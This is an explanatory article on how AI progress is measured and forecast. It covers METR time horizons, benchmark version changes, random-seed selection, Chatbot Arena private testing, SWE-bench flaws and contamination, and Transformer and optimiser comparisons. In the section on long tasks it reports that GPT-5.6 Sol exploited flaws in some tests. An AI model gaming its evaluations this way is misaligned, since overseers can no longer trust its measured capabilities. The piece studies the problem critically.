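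The same multiple can be harder to achieve at one point on this scale than at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose from about four minutes with GPT-4 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which covers most of the easier range, so part of that growth may reflect the choice of tasks.

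### Where the tasks run out

METR's estimates become unreliable above 16 hours because Time Horizon 1.1, the version of its task suite released in January 2026, has too few long tasks. According to the technology site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passes nearly all the others, those five tasks and the assumed shape of the curve determine its estimated horizon. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the suite nearly saturated.

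Estimates somewhat below the limit are fragile too. In March, METR (2026) tested how far Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon depended on its methods. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered it to about 7 hours, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a handful of public research-engineering problems. Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record, and nearly doubled its 80% horizon. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

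Errors in the human times add to this. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be in that group. One attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

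Cheating can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, exploited flaws in some of the tests. In June, METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at about 11 hours if attempts that used these flaws count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the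 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for example if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

METR has since extended the tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The 16-hour limit does not necessarily apply to the new tasks, but a horizon measured partly on them is comparable with an older one only if someone has checked how the two versions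 relate.

### Linking one version to the next

Changing the set of tasks can shift models' estimated time horizons, as happened when METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 in January (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

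Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, summarised the change with a straight line through the seven models that had estimates under both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon)

If *b* were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and growth rates would stay the same. Costa estimated *b* at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, and a tenfold rise to a 16-fold rise. The same models appear to have improved faster only because METR changed the tasks. METR's own estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old version to 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

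The slope is uncertain. The seven pairs in METR's January table give a slope of about 1.26. Costa's estimate probably differs because he used figures collected in August, after METR had corrected a modelling mistake that inflated recent models' horizons more than older models'. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, although their confidence intervals are wide. With seven models, he could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1, and detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models.

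Costa's other comparison, between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, shows that the choice of units can determine whether a new test appears to widen the gaps between models. Suppose a new test lowers every model's log-odds by 1. Scores of 73% and 88% become 50% and 73%. The gap between the two models is unchanged in log-odds but grows from 15 to 23 percentage points. For the six models with scores on both tests, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentage points. The log-odds result would suit an index like the ECI, which relies on that scale, but six models are too few to confirm it. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

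### An audit of the available data

Costa wanted to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis he had planned. He compiled a record of 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. It included training compute estimates for all 35 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and for 8 of the 27 closed models. METR horizons were available for 26 systems, all closed, and only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a horizon.

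A forecaster who wants to know how much ten times the compute lengthens the horizon therefore has seven data points. The missing values are not random, since none of the closed 2026 models in Costa's record has a compute estimate. The ECI partly avoids this problem because open-weight models have ordinary benchmark scores. This let Ho and colleagues compare ability with compute within several generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. But compute estimates are still missing for the leading closed models, which matter most to a forecast of the state of the art.

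Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in his record, or 73%, came from METR. These measurements share tasks and methods, so they can share errors and are not 52 independent checks on the trend. The percentage also depends on how he counted. He appears to have counted 26 systems twice by entering their 50% and 80% horizons separately, even though both come from one fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

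Costa's audit is a single-author preprint. He selected the systems partly for the analysis he had originally planned, so the percentages may not hold for AI evaluation as a whole. The shortage of systems with both kinds of data is a more robust finding, because it follows from what companies disclose and which models METR chooses to test.

### When abilities advance unevenly

Both scales assume that a model's ability is a single quantity. The ECI can rise by the same amount for a model that improves greatly at programming but not at interpreting images as for one that improves moderately at both. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialisation when they compared predicted scores with actual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph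 was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The usual argument for a single scale is that benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so one number captures most of the information in them. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, published by Epoch AI, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first is close to the ECI, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics. The ECI also agrees well with METR's time horizons, even though the two use largely different tests. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured. On the remaining models, the line had an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5, it gives a time horizon of about 180 minutes, compared with METR's estimates of 138 minutes on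 version 1.0 and 214 on version 1.1.

Most individual benchmarks did worse than the index. Eighteen had enough data for the comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time, even though it tests programming, as most of METR's tasks do. These results are a good argument for using an index to forecast general progress.

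Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate across several years of releases, much as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children. This correlation is therefore limited evidence that ability really is one thing. This year's leading models are closer together in overall ability, so differences like Claudiness account for more of the variation between them. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better than the shared scale for forecasting that particular benchmark.

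Correlation between existing benchmarks is also no evidence about abilities that few benchmarks test. The ECI's sources lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and METR's towards software tasks that a program can mark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

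METR's November update is a recent example of this unevenness. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to this kind of work because success can take a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction.

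Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same gap appears in everyday research work. He cites data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. In that data, the length of task completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. The data has the advantage of coming from real work, but the mix of work can change from month to month. If staff give better models harder problems, the measured task length will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

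## How much of a year's reported progress can be reproduced?

There is no reliable figure for deep learning as a whole. When researchers have repeated published experiments, many small gains of one method over another have disappeared, while some larger ones have held up. A forecaster who fits a curve to published scores includes gains that can't be reproduced along with those that can.

Reproducing a result can mean rerunning the original code, writing new code from the published description, or testing whether the conclusion holds on new data. Suppose a paper reports 36 points for a new method and 30 for an old one. Rerunning the code may give 36 again, or 29 with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. A programmer who rebuilds the method from the paper may get only 25. The two methods may also score the same on new test questions, even if everyone agrees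 on the original scores.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for an experiment that others can trace, a measurement of how much the results vary, and a conclusion that does not depend on one undisclosed random seed. It does not require an exact match with the original results.

### How the best of several runs creates a gain

A seed determines, among other things, a network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training examples. Suppose a method averages 30 points over many seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 and a normal distribution. Someone gives the same method a new name, trains it several times and reports only the best run:

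| Number of seeds tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 37.7 |
| 20 | 39.3 |

With five seeds, the renamed method appears to beat the old method's average by almost six points, or 19%, although the two methods are identical. *Let's Play Again* (2019) treats the choice of seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem. The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely chance alone is to produce an impressive result.

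This can happen even when everyone reports honestly. If twenty laboratories each train the method once and publish their scores, a tracker that keeps only the highest will record about 39. The state of the art is by definition the highest score, so it includes some luck. If the number of attempts grows from 2 to 5 to 20 over three years, luck alone raises the record by more than three points a year, which can look like progress.

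### Early studies of reinforcement learning and image generation

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a standard algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal learns to run. Only the random seed differed between runs. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, some of them lopsided, so the result shows that such a difference can arise, but not how often. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

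Reimplementing a method caused larger differences in its score. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO's code on HalfCheetah with the same settings. The original version averaged 1,939 points, the second 834 and the third 205. A new method that scored 1,000 would therefore lose to the original version but beat the other two.

Tuning mattered just as much. PPO, another standard algorithm, averaged 2,201 points on the same task with a small network and −1,180 with a larger one. A program could also get a respectable score without learning the task. In a swimming task, it could get about 130 points by curling up and flailing.

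Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured the role of chance more thoroughly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, allowing only two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. They drew small groups from their 100 runs to see which results such papers might have reported with different luck.

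The median score across games varied so much that a reliable comparison required 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a true improvement of 25% required about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% required about 100. Few laboratories can do that many runs on the full set of Atari games, where even five runs per game take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that one ranking depended on the scoring procedure. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat one called DER, but CURL's developers had used a procedure similar to reporting the highest score reached during training. When both algorithms were scored the same way, DER did far better. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the earlier algorithm on a randomly chosen game, where 50% would mean no improvement. Some of these improvements may be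 real but small, since a small gain could produce a figure of 60%.

This affects the Atari forecasts for 2017. Rainbow's median score was the best at comparable computing power, but its paper reported a single run. The margin of error is therefore unknown, both for the score and for the yearly gain calculated from it.

Image generation had a similar problem with tuning. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each version on each of four image collections, then retrained with the best setting 50 times using different seeds. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the statistical features of generated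 images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

No version of the GAN was consistently best. On photographs of celebrities, WGAN GP scored 30.0, far better than the 55.0 of a version from the original GAN paper (lower is better). On handwritten digits the older version did better, scoring 6.8 to WGAN GP's 20.3. Both gaps were much larger than the variation between seeds, so each would probably appear again in a rerun, but a claim that either method is better in general would be wrong on one of the two datasets.

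Lucic and colleagues also found that a weaker version could beat a better one if it had a much larger tuning budget. If researchers tune their new method carefully but leave the older one on its default settings, the gain they report may therefore come from the tuning. The study used one network design and small images, and the differences between methods might have been clearer in larger systems.

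### Does the problem persist with language models?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can score differently each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports testing nine small open models 20 times on the same mathematics tests. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems from an American school competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

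Other details had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model chooses its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8 points. Published papers differed on all these settings, and the number of attempts used to calculate a reported AIME'24 score ranged from 1 to 64.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, averaging ten attempts under standard conditions. The table gives results for several that started from R1-Distill, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

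| Model | AIME'24 | Gain | AIME'25 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7% | – | 22.3% | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 | 21.3% | −1.0 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 3.3 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 | 27.0% | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 | 30.3% | 8.0 |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for any of its three versions. They concluded that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly.

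That conclusion is probably a little too harsh. It is based on comparing the new models' averages with the spread of R1-Distill's individual attempts, but an average of ten attempts is much more precise than a single one. With standard deviations of about 5 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. The gains on AIME'24 of 6.0 points for STILL-3 and 7.6 for FastCuRL are therefore hard to explain by chance alone.

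But STILL-3's gain nearly vanished on the new questions. The pattern is clearer for LIMR, which started from a larger model by the Chinese company Alibaba and gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, in which training or the choice of settings suits one test. More attempts at AIME'24 would not have revealed the overfitting, because the gain on that test was real.

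Most models trained on worked solutions written by a larger model, however, improved on both AIME'24 and AIME'25. OpenThinker, which was built this way from an Alibaba model, gained 18.2 points on the 2024 questions and 18.7 on the 2025 questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models and did not retrain them, so they could not measure how much a second training run would have changed the results. The models were also small and from early 2025, so the findings do not transfer directly to the leading companies' systems. Chance differences of a few points in evaluation scores are too small to explain the rise in MMLU scores since 2020, but they can easily decide which of two models released in the same month appears to lead.

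### Choosing which score to publish

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts instead of using a fixed set of questions. They see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. For several years, companies cited a high rank there as evidence of progress.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and then release only one. Meta had 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4. This is the same problem as reporting the best of several random seeds, except that the versions may also differ in quality.

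To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap was unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On a chess-style scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

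These experiments are better evidence than the paper's simulation. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

A company can also train on the site's prompts and votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Most of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

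Arena, which runs the site, disputed several of the facts, including a claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. It said the correct share was 40.9%. The disagreement seems to be mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and models that publish only their trained parameters at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena defended private testing by saying that it publishes only the score of the version a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main objection, since a company can still use the private scores to choose which version to release. This choice can inflate the published rating if Arena includes votes cast beforehand, because any luck that helped the chosen version win stays in the rating. If Arena counted only later votes, that luck would tend to disappear, while any real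 advantage with its voters would remain.

### Errors and leaks in the tests

A benchmark can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified, the programming test described earlier, was among the most widely cited measures of progress until OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

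The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the slow rise. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500 problems, had tests that rejected working solutions.

Faults of this kind change the slope of a fitted curve as well as its height. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model can never pass those 82 problems by solving them correctly, so the highest achievable score is 83.6%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a step of 0.35 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but about 1.25, or roughly three and a half times as much, if the ceiling is 83.6%. A forecaster who assumed the higher ceiling would have concluded that progress was slow, even though the models had nearly run out of problems they could pass.

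Contamination, by contrast, raises the score. The solutions to the benchmark's problems are public, so a developer who collects training data from the internet can easily include them. OpenAI found signs that models had been trained on solutions. A model that remembers the original solution can pass even a faulty test, because it may reproduce the specific details the test requires. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the solutions, so contamination tends to make progress look faster than it is.

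The automated tests are also too lenient in places, as METR found with project maintainers, and nobody knows how all these errors balance out.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 problems that it could validate on its own computers, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A score from March may therefore exceed one from January partly because the model had better tools. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has few past scores to extrapolate from.

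### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to repeat the measurement. Averaging *n* independent attempts divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so ten attempts reduce a spread of 5 points to about 1.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small tests. Publishing the seed lets others reproduce the same lucky number, but it doesn't show them what a different seed would give.

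When more runs are too expensive, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. To calculate it, a researcher repeatedly draws random samples from the existing runs, recalculates the overall score each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is much less sensitive than the mean to an extreme score in one game, and it needs fewer runs than the median. In their tests, intervals from ten runs were reliable, but those from three were too narrow.

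Some researchers have adopted the intervals without adding runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explicitly follows the recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports an interquartile mean of 4.98 for its new method on 56 Atari tasks, with a 95% interval from 4.96 to 5.00. That interval is probably too narrow, since it comes from three seeds per task. The ranking still looks reliable because the next-best method scored only 3.17.

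Conferences can require better reporting. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gives authors a reproducibility checklist, which by 2021 asked whether they had reported error bars. The question can reveal that error bars are missing, but adding them may require more runs, and the checklist doesn't provide funding for them. In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the number of attempts ranged from 1 to 64. This suggests that the checklist has had a limited effect on the field, though many of the models they examined appeared outside the conference.

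Held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen, guard against contamination and overfitting. AIME'25 did this for models that developers had tuned on AIME'24. New questions don't stay unseen for long, so some organisations keep theirs secret permanently. The drawback, described in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), is that these private evaluators hide some or all of the testing process. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sound. The OpenAI audit was possible only because the SWE-bench problems were open to inspection.

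Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboard operators publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A forecaster could then see how many attempts it took to get the best result.

AI systems may eventually make replication cheap enough to be routine, and two benchmarks measure how well they do it. In CORE-Bench, a system receives a paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis. In PaperBench, it must rebuild a paper's method without the original code. Costa lists PaperBench among the tests that combine long, realistic work with human comparisons and itemised grading. Neither benchmark measures what share of the literature is sound, because an attempt may fail due to a problem with the paper or with the system. Automated replication will provide better evidence about papers once these systems reliably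 succeed on results that people have already reproduced.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone with access to a closed model can run a benchmark on it and compare the score with the one the company reported. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) describes a case in which the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the difference to changes OpenAI had made in how it ran the test. He thinks the changes were perhaps justifiable, but that they made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

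A rerun of this kind repeats only the final evaluation. Outsiders cannot search the training data for test questions, retrain the model with another seed, or find out how many versions the company tried and discarded. They also cannot always tell whether they have the right model. Singh and colleagues note that a leaderboard entry is not guaranteed to be the version available to customers.

Independent publication does not fill the gap. Of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, six came from peer-reviewed publications and 54 from laboratory releases, a category that includes METR's releases.

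Open models allow much more checking. Hochlehnert and colleagues could download each model and test it under identical conditions, and they published their own code and the models' answers. So the evidence that others can check most thoroughly is about models that are usually behind the state of the art.

### How this changes a forecast

These problems affect a forecast in different ways. Suppose a method's true average score on a benchmark is 20%, 30% and 40% in three successive years, and a forecaster extends a straight line to the fourth:

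| What the forecaster sees | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Forecast for year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Scores inflated by 6 points every year | 26% | 36% | 46% | 56% |
| Inflation growing from 0 to 3 to 6 points | 20% | 33% | 46% | 59% |
| One unselected run a year, standard deviation 5 | 20% ± 5 | 30% ± 5 | 40% ± 5 | 50% ± 7.6 |

Laboratories inflate scores by a constant amount when they report the best of about the same number of runs each year. This raises the starting score but does not change the slope. A forecast of next year's published record can still be accurate, because that record will be inflated too, but the forecast will overstate how well the system typically performs.

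When reported scores become more inflated over time, the trend's slope is too steep, so the error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. More seeds, more private versions, heavier tuning and spreading contamination can all increase the inflation. The trend then tends not to hold on a fresh test, just as LIMR's gain on AIME'24 did not hold on AIME'25. Faulty tests usually have the opposite effect and flatten the curve too early near the top of a benchmark.

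Unselected noise doesn't bias the forecast, but it widens the range considerably. The ± 7.6 in the last row is the standard error of the forecast for the true average. The score published in year 4 comes from a single run, which adds more noise, so an 80% range for that score would extend from about 38% to 62%. A forecaster who treated the three earlier scores as exact would see a perfectly straight line and give a much narrower range.

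How much these problems matter depends on the size of the change being forecast. On a small test such as AIME'24, an expected gain of five points is about the size of the variation between attempts, so a forecast of that gain means little unless it specifies how many attempts count and who chooses among them. Over several years, when scores rise by tens of points, random seeds matter much less, and contamination and faulty questions become the larger risks.

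## Do separate research advances add up?

Separate research advances add up only partly. Some methods improve a system further when researchers combine them, but the total gain is usually much smaller than the published gains suggest. Some gains disappear when another group tests the method, several methods may fix the same weakness, and a gain can grow or shrink as models get larger.

### A decade of search research

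Text retrieval is the research behind search engines. In its standard "ad hoc" task, a system receives a new query and ranks the documents in a fixed collection by relevance. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) supplies shared collections, so researchers could compare results from different years, but they rarely did.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the TREC results in papers from two conferences, covering 1998 to 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant, but there was little evidence that retrieval had improved over the decade. Most researchers had compared their method with a weak baseline, often one that scored below the median of the systems originally entered at TREC. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system from TREC.

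Suppose the best system of 1998 scores 40 points. Over the next decade, ten papers each start from a baseline of 30 and report a new method that scores 33, a gain of 10%. Ten successive gains of 10% would raise a score of 30 to 78, but the best system is still the one from 1998. Every paper can be correct, because a significance test only shows that the new method beats the baseline its developers chose. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, therefore argued that baselines matter too.

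The plateau did not last. Lin (2018) was still criticising retrieval researchers for "cherry-picked points of comparison" and complaining of hype about neural networks. He withdrew the complaint about hype in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing rapid progress within months. A long run of published improvements had added up to little, and then a short period brought large gains. A forecaster could not have known which to expect by counting papers.

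### Six Atari methods in one program

Separate methods can also combine well. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) took DQN, a program that plays Atari games by learning to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and added six improvements to it. They called the combined system Rainbow, and then removed the improvements one at a time. The table gives each method's median human-normalised score from earlier tests and the effect of removing it from Rainbow.

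| Method | What it changes | Median before Rainbow | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Chooses an action with one network and values it with another, which reduces overestimates | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritised replay | Learns more often from experiences it predicted badly | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
| Dueling network | Values the situation separately from each action | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant change |
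| Multi-step learning | Learns from the rewards of several steps at once | Not reported | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the spread of future rewards, not only the average | 164% | Clear drop later in training |
| Noisy networks | Adds adjustable randomness so that the program explores | 118% | Some drop, varying by game |

Prioritised replay and multi-step learning mattered most. The full program did better than a version missing either one in 53 of 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important, although removing it made no difference for the first 40 million frames.

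Rainbow's median of 223% was well above that of any single method, so combining the methods helped, but by much less than the separate results implied. DQN had a median of 79%. Adding to that each method's gain over the version it extended gives 298%, even without multi-step learning, and multiplying the gains gives about 560%. These calculations are rough, because medians across games don't strictly add or multiply and the scores came from several papers.

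Double Q-learning illustrates why the gains overlap. It raised DQN's median from 79% to 117%, but contributed little to Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's distributional method was already preventing the overestimates that double Q-learning corrects. That method could only represent total rewards between −10 and +10, and the true totals were often higher, so the program tended to underestimate them.

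Removing one method at a time measures what each adds when the other five are present. If two methods have the same effect, removing either makes little difference, even if removing both would greatly reduce performance. Hessel and colleagues also deliberately chose methods that addressed different problems in the same program, which made a large combined gain more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later work found that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between the methods, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

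### Do changes to the Transformer transfer?

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind today's large language models. Its attention mechanism determines how much each word influences the interpretation of the others. Researchers have proposed many changes to the design, but developers have adopted few.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one code library. They compared each with the same 223-million-parameter Transformer, with the training settings fixed and either the parameter count or the computation about the same. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement.

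The successful methods were mostly small changes, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, or methods invented in the same code library used for the tests. One small change, using a different mathematical function called SwiGLU inside the network, reduced the error in predicting text early in training from 2.182 to 2.127, about ten times the variation between runs. The success of methods from the same library suggests that unreported details of the code can determine whether a method works.

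The methods may have failed because they were reimplemented incorrectly, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Poor settings could also explain the failures. The researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and reduced its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This is only one method, though, and others might have benefited more from tuning.

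*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Three runs of the unmodified model averaged 48.3% on a set of 12 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six changes raised the score by more than two standard deviations, six lowered it by more than two, and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds.

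The results for the larger model, which had 3 billion parameters, were also more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Seven changes that had looked promising all beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model only once at that size, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were.

They also tested two changes to attention, QK-Norm and Selective Attention, both separately and together:

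| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters | Gain at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Selective Attention | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Both | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |

If the gains added up, the combination would have gained about 0.9 points on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger one. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the combination may not be worse than QK-Norm alone. Still, a shortfall of more than a point on the larger model is hard to explain by chance if its results vary between runs about as much as the smaller model's.

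### Faster optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard for language models, and the developers of many alternatives have claimed theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. An optimiser that is twice as fast reaches the same error with half the training text.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced many claims of twofold speedups over AdamW to a badly tuned version of AdamW, whose settings several papers had copied from GPT-3. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast.

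Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned the optimiser AdamW and ten alternatives. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. These alternatives can also increase the computation in each training step by up to about 10%, enough to cancel much of a 1.1-fold speedup. The researchers extrapolated the largest model's settings from smaller models instead of tuning them directly, so imperfect settings may explain part of the decline.

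The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was the fastest at low ratios of text to parameters, but two others overtook it when there was much more text. A study published at about the same time ranked Muon below some improved versions of AdamW, perhaps because the study's training runs processed less text per step. Still, the developers of the large language model Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon to train it.

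Even if every claim were right, these gains could not all be combined. A training run normally uses one optimiser, so a developer choosing among ten optimisers that each double training speed would get a twofold gain, not a thousandfold one.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

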